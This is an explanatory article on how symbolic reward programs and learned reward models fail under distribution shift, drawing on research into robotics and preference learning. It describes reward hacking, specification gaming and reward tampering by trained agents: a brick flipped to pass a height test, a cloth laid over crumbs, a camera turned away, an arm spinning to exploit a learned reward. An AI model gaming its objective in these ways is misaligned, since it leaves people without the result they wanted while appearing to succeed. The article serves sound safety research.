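# How Symbolic and Learned Objectives Fail under Distribution Shift

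## Symbolic and learned objectives, and what distribution shift is

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use the method for robots, game-playing programs and language models. The scoring rule is the system's objective during training and takes two main forms. A *symbolic objective* is an explicit program of rules, measurements and thresholds. A *learned objective*, or *reward model*, is a neural network fitted to data such as human judgements. Both are substitutes for what the designers want, which is harder to write down, and both can go wrong in situations that the rules or the data did not cover. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations an objective was built for and the situations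 in which it is used.

### One table, scored two ways

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave cleaning a table as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write. Picture a robot arm with a cloth, standing at a white kitchen table that has dark crumbs and a white cup on it, with a camera overhead. At any moment the table, the crumbs, the cup and the arm are in some *state*. The arm takes an *action*, such as sliding the cloth two centimetres to the left, and a new state follows. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*, usually a neural network, and it may be stochastic, meaning that it assigns probabilities to several actions instead of fixing on one. Each step earns a number, the *reward* $r_t$. The *return* of a whole attempt adds these numbers up, with later ones counting for a little less:

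$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$, written $J(\pi)$, is its average return, and training searches for policies with high value.

The designers want a clean table, an unbroken cup and a dry floor. That is the *true objective*, and no sensor measures it. What the robot trains on is a *proxy*, which might be this program:

```
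reward = -0.1 * motor_effort
if dark_pixels(camera) < 50:
    reward += 10
if cup_height < table_height:
    reward -= 5
```

The program adds 10 to the robot's score whenever the camera image holds fewer than 50 dark pixels, subtracts 5 if the cup has left the table, and subtracts a little for effort. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, notes that software can compute the distance between objects from their positions, but cleanliness needs some other kind of evidence. This programmer chose dark pixels. A puddle on the floor does not lower the robot's score, because no line of the program measures puddles.

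The alternative is to fit a network to people's comparisons. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. A reward network $\hat r$ assigns a number to every observation $o$ and action $a$, and the sum over a clip predicts the person's choice:

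$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise preferences into scores. If the network's totals for two clips are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is about 73%. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way. Fitting the network means minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the clip the person picked. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the network's parameters more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which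 caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the totals are.

The policy and the reward network are trained at the same time. The policy produces new clips, people compare some of them, and the comparisons are used to update the reward network. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still starts from the same formula and loss as the standard framework.

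The formula does not fully determine $\hat r$. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction between clips of equal length, so these predictions depend only on differences in reward. More importantly, the comparisons constrain $\hat r$ only on the kinds of scene that appeared in the clips. The network will still output a number for a table unlike any of them, but only by extrapolating.

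### Form and origin

Whether an objective is a program or a network is a matter of *form*. This is easy to confuse with its *origin*, which is whether someone wrote it down or a procedure fitted it to data. For example, we could get the threshold of 50 dark pixels from data by collecting photographs of tables that people called clean or dirty and choosing the number that separates them best, but the result would still be a five-line program.

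Real systems mix the two in this way. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), the designer chooses the reward terms and combines them linearly, and answers to preference queries narrow down the weights. *GRACE* (2025) and *Beyond Pixels* (2026) go further and search for reward code that fits demonstrations. Other systems have a language model write the code from a task description. All of these count as symbolic objectives because an explicit program computes the score. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that such a program can be precise as code and still misaligned with the intended behaviour if its variables miss something important about the task.

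An experiment that compares a hand-written program with a fitted network changes both the form of the objective and its origin, so a difference in how they fail could come from either. A program fitted to ten demonstrations may share a weakness with a network fitted to ten demonstrations, because ten demonstrations cover very few situations.

### Three kinds of shift

We can write the reward as $r = f(O(s))$, where $s$ is the real state of the world, $O$ turns that state into the image or numbers that reach the objective, and $f$ is the program or network. The environment and the policy determine which states occur, so a shift can start in either of them. It can also start in $O$ or in the judgements that $f$ was meant to match.

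Distribution shift can come from a new environment, such as when the robot is moved to a dark walnut table. Every pixel is now dark, so the program withholds its 10 points however well the arm wipes. This is a *false negative*, a good outcome that the objective doesn't reward. The network learned from clips of a white table, so its score for the walnut one is hard to predict. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose strategies for cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Shifts like this can be severe, but nothing selects them for being severe.

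**Optimization-induced shift.** Here the kitchen stays the same and the policy changes. Early in training the arm flails, and the rules and clips cover most of what it does. Suppose it accidentally leaves its white cloth over the crumbs. The camera finds no dark pixels, the program gives a reward, and training reinforces the behavior until the arm does it regularly. This is a *false positive*, a bad outcome that the objective rewards. Amodei and colleagues described two similar cases. One robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. Another is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, so it pours bleach down the drain. Bleach use ordinarily tracks cleaning, but the correlation breaks when the robot is rewarded for using bleach. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law.

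The same thing happens to networks. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimization pushes a language model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial correlates of quality. Unlike a change of table, this shift involves training that selects for states the objective scores too highly. A reward model can be accurate on almost every recorded clip and still be a poor target, because its average error is a poor guide to its errors in the states that training selects. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, judged distribution shift a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, in part because an intact reward model can sometimes be used to retrain a policy that a shift has broken.

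**Sensors, labels or formats can change** while the crumbs and the arm's behaviour stay the same. For example, someone replaces the camera with one that takes darker pictures, or the household starts to care about streaks that nobody minded when people compared the clips. In language-model training, the equivalent might be a correct answer in a notation that the checking program cannot read. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes a learned reward that is out of date because preferences have changed from one that the policy exploits. Giving old preference data less weight addresses the first problem. Penalising the policy for moving far from a trusted starting policy limits exploitation, but it corrects neither kind of reward.

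The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. An arm that knocks the camera round to face a blank wall has changed its own sensor, and training may well reinforce that behavior. Leike and colleagues call this *reward tampering*, which covers interference with the observations, the human feedback, the reward model's code or the memory that holds its output. They distinguish it from *reward gaming*, which exploits a mistake in the reward function without interfering with any of these. Putting the cloth over the crumbs is closer to gaming, though this is debatable.

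### When a proxy can be hacked

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy while the true objective falls or fails to improve. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made a strict version of the idea precise. Two reward functions, with values $J_1$ and $J_2$, are *hackable* relative to an environment and a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

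$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy improves performance under one reward and worsens it under the other. If no change of policy does this, the rewards are *unhackable*.

The paper's example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is truly worth twice as much. A proxy that also gives 1 for the bedroom but still 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen never reverses a ranking. From this second proxy, one might hope that a careful designer could safely leave out minor details.

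In general that hope fails. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and rewards depend on the current step, not the history. It considers all stationary stochastic policies, meaning every rule that assigns probabilities to actions from the current state alone. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, as a constant reward does. So if neither reward is trivial, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true objective is hackable.

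The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy visits them, with later visits discounted. If we treat these discounted visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward is a direction in which value rises. Stochastic policies fill a region with room to move in every direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in policy therefore raises value under one and lowers it under the other. The only exceptions are when both rewards point the same way or one has no direction, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

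In the house example, the supposedly safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but the true reward gives them 0.5 and 1, so the ranking flips. Deterministic policies are safer in this respect, because a finite environment has only finitely many of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit counts, every reward has some non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not solve the problem, since those sets still allow visit counts to vary in every direction.

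The theorem alone might suggest more cause for worry than there is. Its definition of hackability is symmetric, so it also counts strange policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective. Training is unlikely to find those; in the paper's example, an agent learning to wash dishes will hardly solve climate change on the way. A hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily be hacked. The result also holds within one fixed environment, and a proxy that agrees with the true objective there can disagree with it in a new one. If a rim around the table keeps the cup from ever falling, the program ranks policies the same with or without its cup penalty. Without the rim, the two versions rank them differently. The proof applies whether a program or a network computes the reward, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

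### The claim that programs break and networks drift

A common view holds that the two forms nevertheless fail in characteristic ways. A symbolic objective supposedly works until the system reaches a state that the objective's author did not foresee, and then fails abruptly and catastrophically. A learned objective supposedly drifts smoothly away from what people want and gets exploited along the way. This view combines several separate properties, including abruptness and severity. An *abrupt* failure is a large loss of true performance after a small change in state, training or capability. *Severity* is how bad the outcome is, and even a slow decline can have a very bad outcome.

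The vocabulary dates from the 1980s. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems, which encoded a specialist's knowledge in a program, "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually couldn't recognize their own limits. His main example was MYCIN, a rule-based program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. When given a bacterium missing from its database, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline, and McCarthy observed that the patient would most likely be dead by the end of the treatment. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted the passage and proposed giving programs a vast store of common-sense knowledge to fall back on. Connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of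 simple units, proposed a different solution. Their networks matched patterns by degree, so a partial or faulty input could still produce a reasonable output, which they called "graceful degradation". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn described the connectionist complaint that a rule-based program can usually do nothing when no rule matches. They rejected this as an argument against symbolic systems in general, replying that all-or-none operation is not intrinsic to such systems and that perfectly natural symbolic models do without it.

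The table-wiping program shows they are right. If its threshold is replaced with a small penalty for every dark pixel, the reward changes gradually as the crumbs disappear, but the program is as symbolic as before. MYCIN is also a less clear-cut example than its reputation suggests. The physician could see that it refused to accept a new bacterium, but its cholera advice looked like any other recommendation.

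Another problem with applying the old argument to rewards is that graceful degradation meant tolerance of noise, damage and incomplete inputs, which are not selected to cause the worst possible error. Training a policy comes close to searching for that error. Amodei and colleagues warned that a learned reward over many dimensions may be open to hacking if it is pathologically high along even one of them, even if it is well behaved along the others. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments with both hand-specified and learned proxies in which the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

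## How a symbolic objective fails in states its author did not foresee

To see where a reward program can break, it helps to take a real one apart. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second. Their appendix gives several versions of the reward, and one of them amounts to this:

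```
if stacked(brick1, brick2):     reward = 1.0
elif height(brick1) > 3 cm:     reward = 0.25
elif near(hand, brick1):        reward = 0.125
else:                           reward = 0
```

The program starts from *measured features*, which are numbers such as the height of the first brick above the table, the positions of points on or near the two bricks, and the position of the "pinch site" where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. *Predicates* compare these numbers with thresholds and return yes or no. For example, `near` is true when the pinch site lies inside an imaginary box around the first brick. *Weights* set how much each yes is worth. The last line is the *default branch*, which covers every state that no predicate picks out, including those nobody thought about.

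With this version, and with both bricks starting on the table, the arm learned only to grasp. It learned the whole task only after Popov and colleagues added two terms that rise smoothly, one as the hand nears the first brick and one as the held brick nears the second. In the printed formula for the new version, the second smooth term uses the position of the hand instead of the spot above the second brick, which the definition uses. This is presumably a misprint, since the arm did learn to stack. But code with the same error would give the arm the top reward for the carrying stage, 0.5 per step, just for keeping the brick between its fingers.

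### Four ways to go wrong

The simplest failure is a missing term. Popov and colleagues report that the rewards for reaching and grasping sometimes taught the arm a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. The program measures the brick's height but not how the fingers hold it, so an unsuitable grip gets the same 0.25 as a useful one. This is a false positive. The reward stays level while the true prospects of stacking fall, so the error wouldn't show in a plot of the reward. If the missing term stands for something good, the error is a false negative, and the reward also stays level.

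Omissions are hard to avoid because designers write the reward before they know what the agent will encounter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this by assuming that, given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment. To reduce the damage, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* proposes deriving the reward terms from outcomes the designer cares about instead of from intermediate behaviours like reaching and grasping. This should help with bad grips, but it can't help with outcomes the designer never thinks of.

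A predicate can also be true in a state its author did not foresee, such as when the cloth covers the crumbs in the table-wiping example. This is a false positive too, but here the reward jumps at the threshold by the predicate's full weight, while the true value does not change.

A measurement can also stop corresponding to the property its author intended it to capture. Popov and colleagues avoided one such failure by measuring the gap between the bricks along the second brick's own axes rather than the table's, since the second brick is free to move. With the table's axes, a position just above the second brick would have been on its studs only while that brick stood upright. Once it toppled, the program would have rewarded the first brick for resting on the other's side wall (a false positive) and given no reward for a brick pressed properly onto the studs (a false negative). No threshold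 in the code would have marked the change. The same problem can arise on hardware, which needs extra instruments to replace the exact positions a simulator supplies. Popov and colleagues suggest that a contact sensor on the second brick could replace the stacking test, but a finger pressing on the sensor might also trigger it.

Finally, a good state can match no predicate and receive the default reward. When the default is 0, this is a false negative, and the reward drops at the edge of the last predicate that was true. Popov and colleagues saw an arm that did not learn to stack because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose the arm needs ten steps to cross that gap, in the version with no reward for being near. It loses 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 in reward, then earns 0.75 more per step than it did before the gap, so it is ahead after four steps. A planner that knew this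 would cross the gap, but a learner that has never completed a stack has only seen the reward fall when it lowers the brick. The checking program that cannot read a correct answer's notation has the same fault. In a program made of penalties, though, the default is usually no penalty, so an unforeseen harm goes unpenalized, which is a false positive.

Continuous scores can soften these jumps, but they don't supply a missing term or repair a measurement.

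### The flipped brick

The best-known failure from this project involves the grasping test. Popov and colleagues (2017) chose 3 cm as a height "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While they were designing the reward, one agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program measured height from the wrong reference point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the brick's bottom face and adds that the reward applied only when the arm was not touching the brick, which is hard to reconcile with a reward for grasping. Popov and colleagues mention neither detail and don't print the faulty formula.

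Some made-up dimensions show how the error works. Take a cube 4 cm on each side and keep the 3 cm threshold.

| Position of the brick | Height of bottom face | Height of centre |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 cm | 2 cm |
| On its side | 2 cm (middle of the face) | 2 cm |
| Upside down | 4 cm | 2 cm |
| Upright, held 5 cm up | 5 cm | 7 cm |

If height is measured from the brick's bottom face, an upside-down brick passes the test and earns 0.25 per step, but if it is measured from the centre, no position on the table passes. The comment about what is "only possible" is a claim about every position the brick can reach without being held. That claim is false for the bottom face, and it can fail even for the centre. If the first brick lies crookedly across the second, its centre is about 6 cm up with no hand near it.

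An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds. Ignoring discounting, an arm that flips the brick by step 30 collects 120 × 0.25 = 30. An arm that lifts the brick at step 40 and stacks it at step 70 collects 30 × 0.25 + 80 × 1 = 87.5. Under these assumptions, stacking earns more than flipping even by the program's own score. But flipping is probably much easier to find, since clumsy movements will tip a brick over long before they stack one. A reward hack only has to score higher than the other policies exploration has found, even if it isn't the optimum of the proxy.

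Krakovna and colleagues point out that intermediate rewards can also change which policy is best, as in a boat-racing game where an agent circled to hit the same targets. *Potential-based* shaping avoids this by rewarding the change in some measure of progress, so that gains and losses cancel around any loop. With no discounting, a potential-based version of the grasping reward would give the flipping arm 0.25 once instead of 30 over the episode. The test would still be wrong, but the arm would gain much less from it. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller specification of the final state would require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the top of the blue brick. It is easy to leave out one of these conditions. After Popov and colleagues corrected their reward, the trained arm stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

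### Treating the written reward as evidence

Popov and colleagues could fix the grasping test because they watched the arm exploit it. When a robot meets something new after deployment, nobody is there to notice the problem and fix the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it.

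"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who programs a robot to drive to a target. The designer expects dirt paths and grass, wants the robot to keep off the grass, and tests a reward on maps with only these terrains. The real world also contains lava. A reward that ignores lava would have produced the same behaviour on every test map as one that heavily penalizes it, so the designer's choice of the first is not evidence that lava is acceptable.

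To make this precise, let $\phi(\xi)$ be a list of features for a route $\xi$, such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses. The reward is a weighted sum, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. The designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind and writes proxy weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes that a robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write proxies that produce truly good behaviour in training:

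$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at this. At $\beta = 0$ every proxy is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the designer almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round and gives the probability of any candidate $w$ for the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

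$P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees the proxy. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable merely by giving every behaviour a high reward. In a training environment without lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is 0 for every possible proxy, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$. The robot learns nothing about that weight and keeps its prior, whatever lava weight the designer put in the proxy.

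Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly is usually infeasible because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward, as if the robot had watched $\beta$ expert demonstrations with features $\tilde\phi$.

The robot still has to act on its uncertainty, and averaging over it would waste it. Suppose the target is worth 1, each step costs 0.1, the direct route takes three steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour takes seven steps. Say the robot considers lava weights of −2, 0 and 2 equally likely. On average the direct route is worth 0.7 and the detour 0.3, the same as if lava were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead chose the route with the best worst case over sampled weights:

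$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

In the worst case the direct route is worth −1.3, so the robot takes the detour. A stricter version, which takes the minimum separately at each step, was more robust in their tests. They suspect this is because a single sampled weight vector no longer has to be the worst for every terrain.

An action's worst-case reward depends on where zero lies. If we shift the features so that one of two actions scores 0 under every candidate reward function, the planner picks that action unless the other beats it under all of them. The zero point is usually arbitrary, so the rewards need a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines. The average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

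The main experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" used a grid world called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In one condition, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the other, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided the lava in both conditions, while the robot that took the proxy literally often drove into it.

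In two harder conditions, each terrain produced a noisy list of 50 numbers instead of an indicator, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. In the first, the designer's reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, and inverse reward design worked about as well as before. In the second, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then rewarded the labels. Every method did worse in this condition because the classifier had no label for lava and often labelled at least one lava cell as the target.

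As that last result suggests, the method's most important assumption is that the robot can observe the new feature. In the notation $r = f(O(s))$, inverse reward design makes the robot uncertain about $f$ but does not change $O$. If the overhead camera never shows the floor, no pixel distinguishes a puddle from a dry floor, so the reward has no weight for puddles that the robot could be uncertain about. The feature must also appear in a usable form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain encoded as red, green and blue values, where probably no linear reward would match what the designer wants, in which case the prior excludes the right reward. The method also needs to know which environment the designer had in mind, and it treats the designer's errors as random instead of systematic. The experiments used random or preset proxies and involved no human designers.

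A robot that avoids unfamiliar things because they might be lava will also avoid a giant pot of gold. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the agent ask the designer questions. In its example, the designer tunes a reward for buying flights until the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, but forgets to penalize red-eye flights. Plain inverse reward design can infer only that the nonstop flight was the best of that batch. The active version asks the designer to choose between two candidate rewards, one that would make the agent buy a $6 red-eye and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight, and learns from the answer that red-eyes are bad. With small random queries and a simulated designer, its test performance overtook that of plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018)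 has the designer write a separate proxy reward for each of several training environments, then combines the proxies as independent pieces of evidence, so that one environment may supply information another lacks. Both approaches still need the reward to include a feature for whatever the designer forgot, such as whether a flight is a red-eye.

### When a concept stops referring to anything

Popov and colleagues' reward reads positions from the simulator, so the brick's height is defined in every state the program could meet, and nothing the arm learns can change what "height" means. An agent that plans with its own model of the world has no such assurance, because the model can change. If its goal is a function of objects in the old model, the new model may not contain them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines this problem, using *ontology*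 to mean the set of states and entities in an agent's model. De Blanc imagines an agent that learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal becomes a function without a valid input. This can happen only if the agent evaluates the goal on its own model.

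De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. Suppose $U$ assigns values to the states of the old ontology $O_0$, and $\phi$ maps each state of the new ontology $O_1$ to a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state by averaging $U$ over that distribution. De Blanc chooses $\phi$ and a map in the other direction so that each model reproduces the other's predictions about actions and observations as closely as possible. He scores the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

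His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, wants to stand at the right end, and discovers that there are really five cells. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map matches the new right end to the old one with near certainty and splits the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as it should. But this example is easy because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor, which identifies the goal in both models. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the same map would have given the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5, and the old goal does not determine whether the middle cell should have that value.

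De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and said it was intractable for large ontologies. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", given how many philosophical problems lie underneath. Another asked why he had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when the two distributions swap places. (De Blanc's score does add up the mismatch in both directions.)

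An agent with no way to translate its objective into a new model of the world may crash or, worse, keep planning competently for a world that doesn't exist. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change and whose model consists of everyday objects. When a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the utility function receives a list of particles instead of coins, and the robot crashes. *Ontology identification*, an essay from the Arbital wiki, considers an agent with unlimited computing power that must make as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Its designers let it consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, it therefore concludes that it is watching the output of an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum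 physics. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer.

People seem to cope with such a change in ontology. Wei Dai suggests that we keep our old ontology of selves, other people and objects, and use physics only when we need a better prediction. A commenter on Wei Dai's post went further and argued that a goal about high-level objects already refers to the real world, because a definite process turns the world into our picture of it and we can apply the goal to that picture. This seems right for a robot with a working coin detector, and the upgrade need not have changed its goal. But the older problem returns of how the detector classifies objects unlike any it was built for.

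An agent could also avoid the problem by valuing only its own sensor readings, which keep their format whatever it learns. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world and not the readings. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) reviews arguments that such agents would feed themselves false observations if they could. Hibbard suggests writing the goal as a description to be matched against whatever model the agent learns. In his toy example, the agent must predict "the environment variable that is not observed". After training, its model contains exactly one hidden variable, so the description fits. The agent then has a reason to keep its sensors accurate, because it needs them for its predictions. If the model had contained no hidden variable, or two, the description would have failed. Hibbard expects human designers to know enough about the physical world to write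 descriptions that fit.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when a translation between two models must exist. The models make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but use different hidden variables, which in each model account for all of the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$. *Natural Latents* proves that a hidden variable of the first model is guaranteed to be a function of the second model's hidden variables exactly when it can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. This condition is sufficient because the second model's hidden variables account for all of the dependence, so they must determine anything that each set of observations reveals on its own. Without the condition, a translation isn't guaranteed, since the second model might use $X_1$ as its hidden variable and lose anything that $X_1$ doesn't reveal. The result holds approximately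 when the conditions hold approximately.

One of their examples is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, well-separated regions share a temperature and are otherwise independent, so any one region is enough to determine it. This suggests that the problem facing de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent was less serious than it looked, at least if the agent's old and new physics agree about the observations in question. However, many concepts will not meet the theorem's conditions, and the theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it.

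A translation does not settle every case either. Once the diamond-making agent knows about neutrons, it can see that carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier. The old goal never distinguished the two, so it does not determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The Arbital essay argues that such choices are partly about values. The agent could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is also a concept in its old model, so it would first have to find them in the new one.

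## How a neural reward model fails away from its training data

The diamond-making agent's old goal did not determine whether carbon-14 counted. Training data can similarly leave a learned reward undetermined for some cases, but the network still outputs a number for them, and that number looks no different from its other outputs.

Suppose $x_1$ is the weight of crumbs removed from the kitchen table, in grams, and $x_2$ is the number of strokes the cloth has made. The true reward is $x_1$, and people label each clip with exactly that value. In every training clip, each stroke removes one gram, so $x_1 = x_2$. A simple reward model, $\hat r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, therefore equals $(w_1 + w_2)x_1$ on these clips. Fitting the labels makes the weights sum to 1 but doesn't determine either weight. In the state (0, 10), where the arm has made ten strokes and removed nothing, the true reward is 0,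 but the model predicts $10w_2$.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Error on training clips | Score for (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 10 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | −10 |

If both weights start at zero, gradient descent ends with both at 0.5, because the two inputs are always equal and so produce equal updates. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours this equal split, because its squared weights sum to 0.5, compared with 1 for weights of 1 and 0. More clips of the same kind would not change this result, but a single labelled clip of ten useless strokes would force $w_2$ to 0 and $w_1$ to 1.

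The harm from the wrong split depends on what the agent can do. Suppose scrubbing makes one stroke and removes one gram per second, and waving the cloth in the air makes three strokes per second. The equal-split model gives a reward of 1 per second for scrubbing and 1.5 for waving, so training will favour waving. If the agent could wave only once per second, waving would earn 0.5, so the agent would keep scrubbing and nobody would notice the error.

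Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when the data cannot determine it. A feature like $x_2$, which predicts the reward in training but doesn't cause it, is *spurious*, and a model's reliance on such a feature is called *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" for causal confusion that arises while fitting a reward. The policy can go wrong in a similar way even when the reward is correct. In training levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right, and agents learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

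Some of the ambiguity that the training data leave in the reward is harmless. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, note that multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. Shifting weight from crumbs to strokes does neither, so it may change the best policy.

### Accurate on held-out data, wrong in use

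Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a case like the strokes and crumbs in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. In nearly all the training data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its distance from the mouth and its signed position relative to the mouth decreased together. The network learned to reward a lower signed position, which keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

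Their experiments covered three simulated tasks with known true rewards: reaching a target, feeding, and scratching an itch. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to get good and bad behaviour, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They fitted a small network to these comparisons, trained policies for a million steps using its output as the reward, and averaged the results over three runs.

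| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies higher than the policies trained on the true reward, so a weak training algorithm doesn't explain these results. In the reaching task, the learned reward was 45.0 for the policy trained on it and 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The first policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the spinning arm moved far faster than any example in that data.

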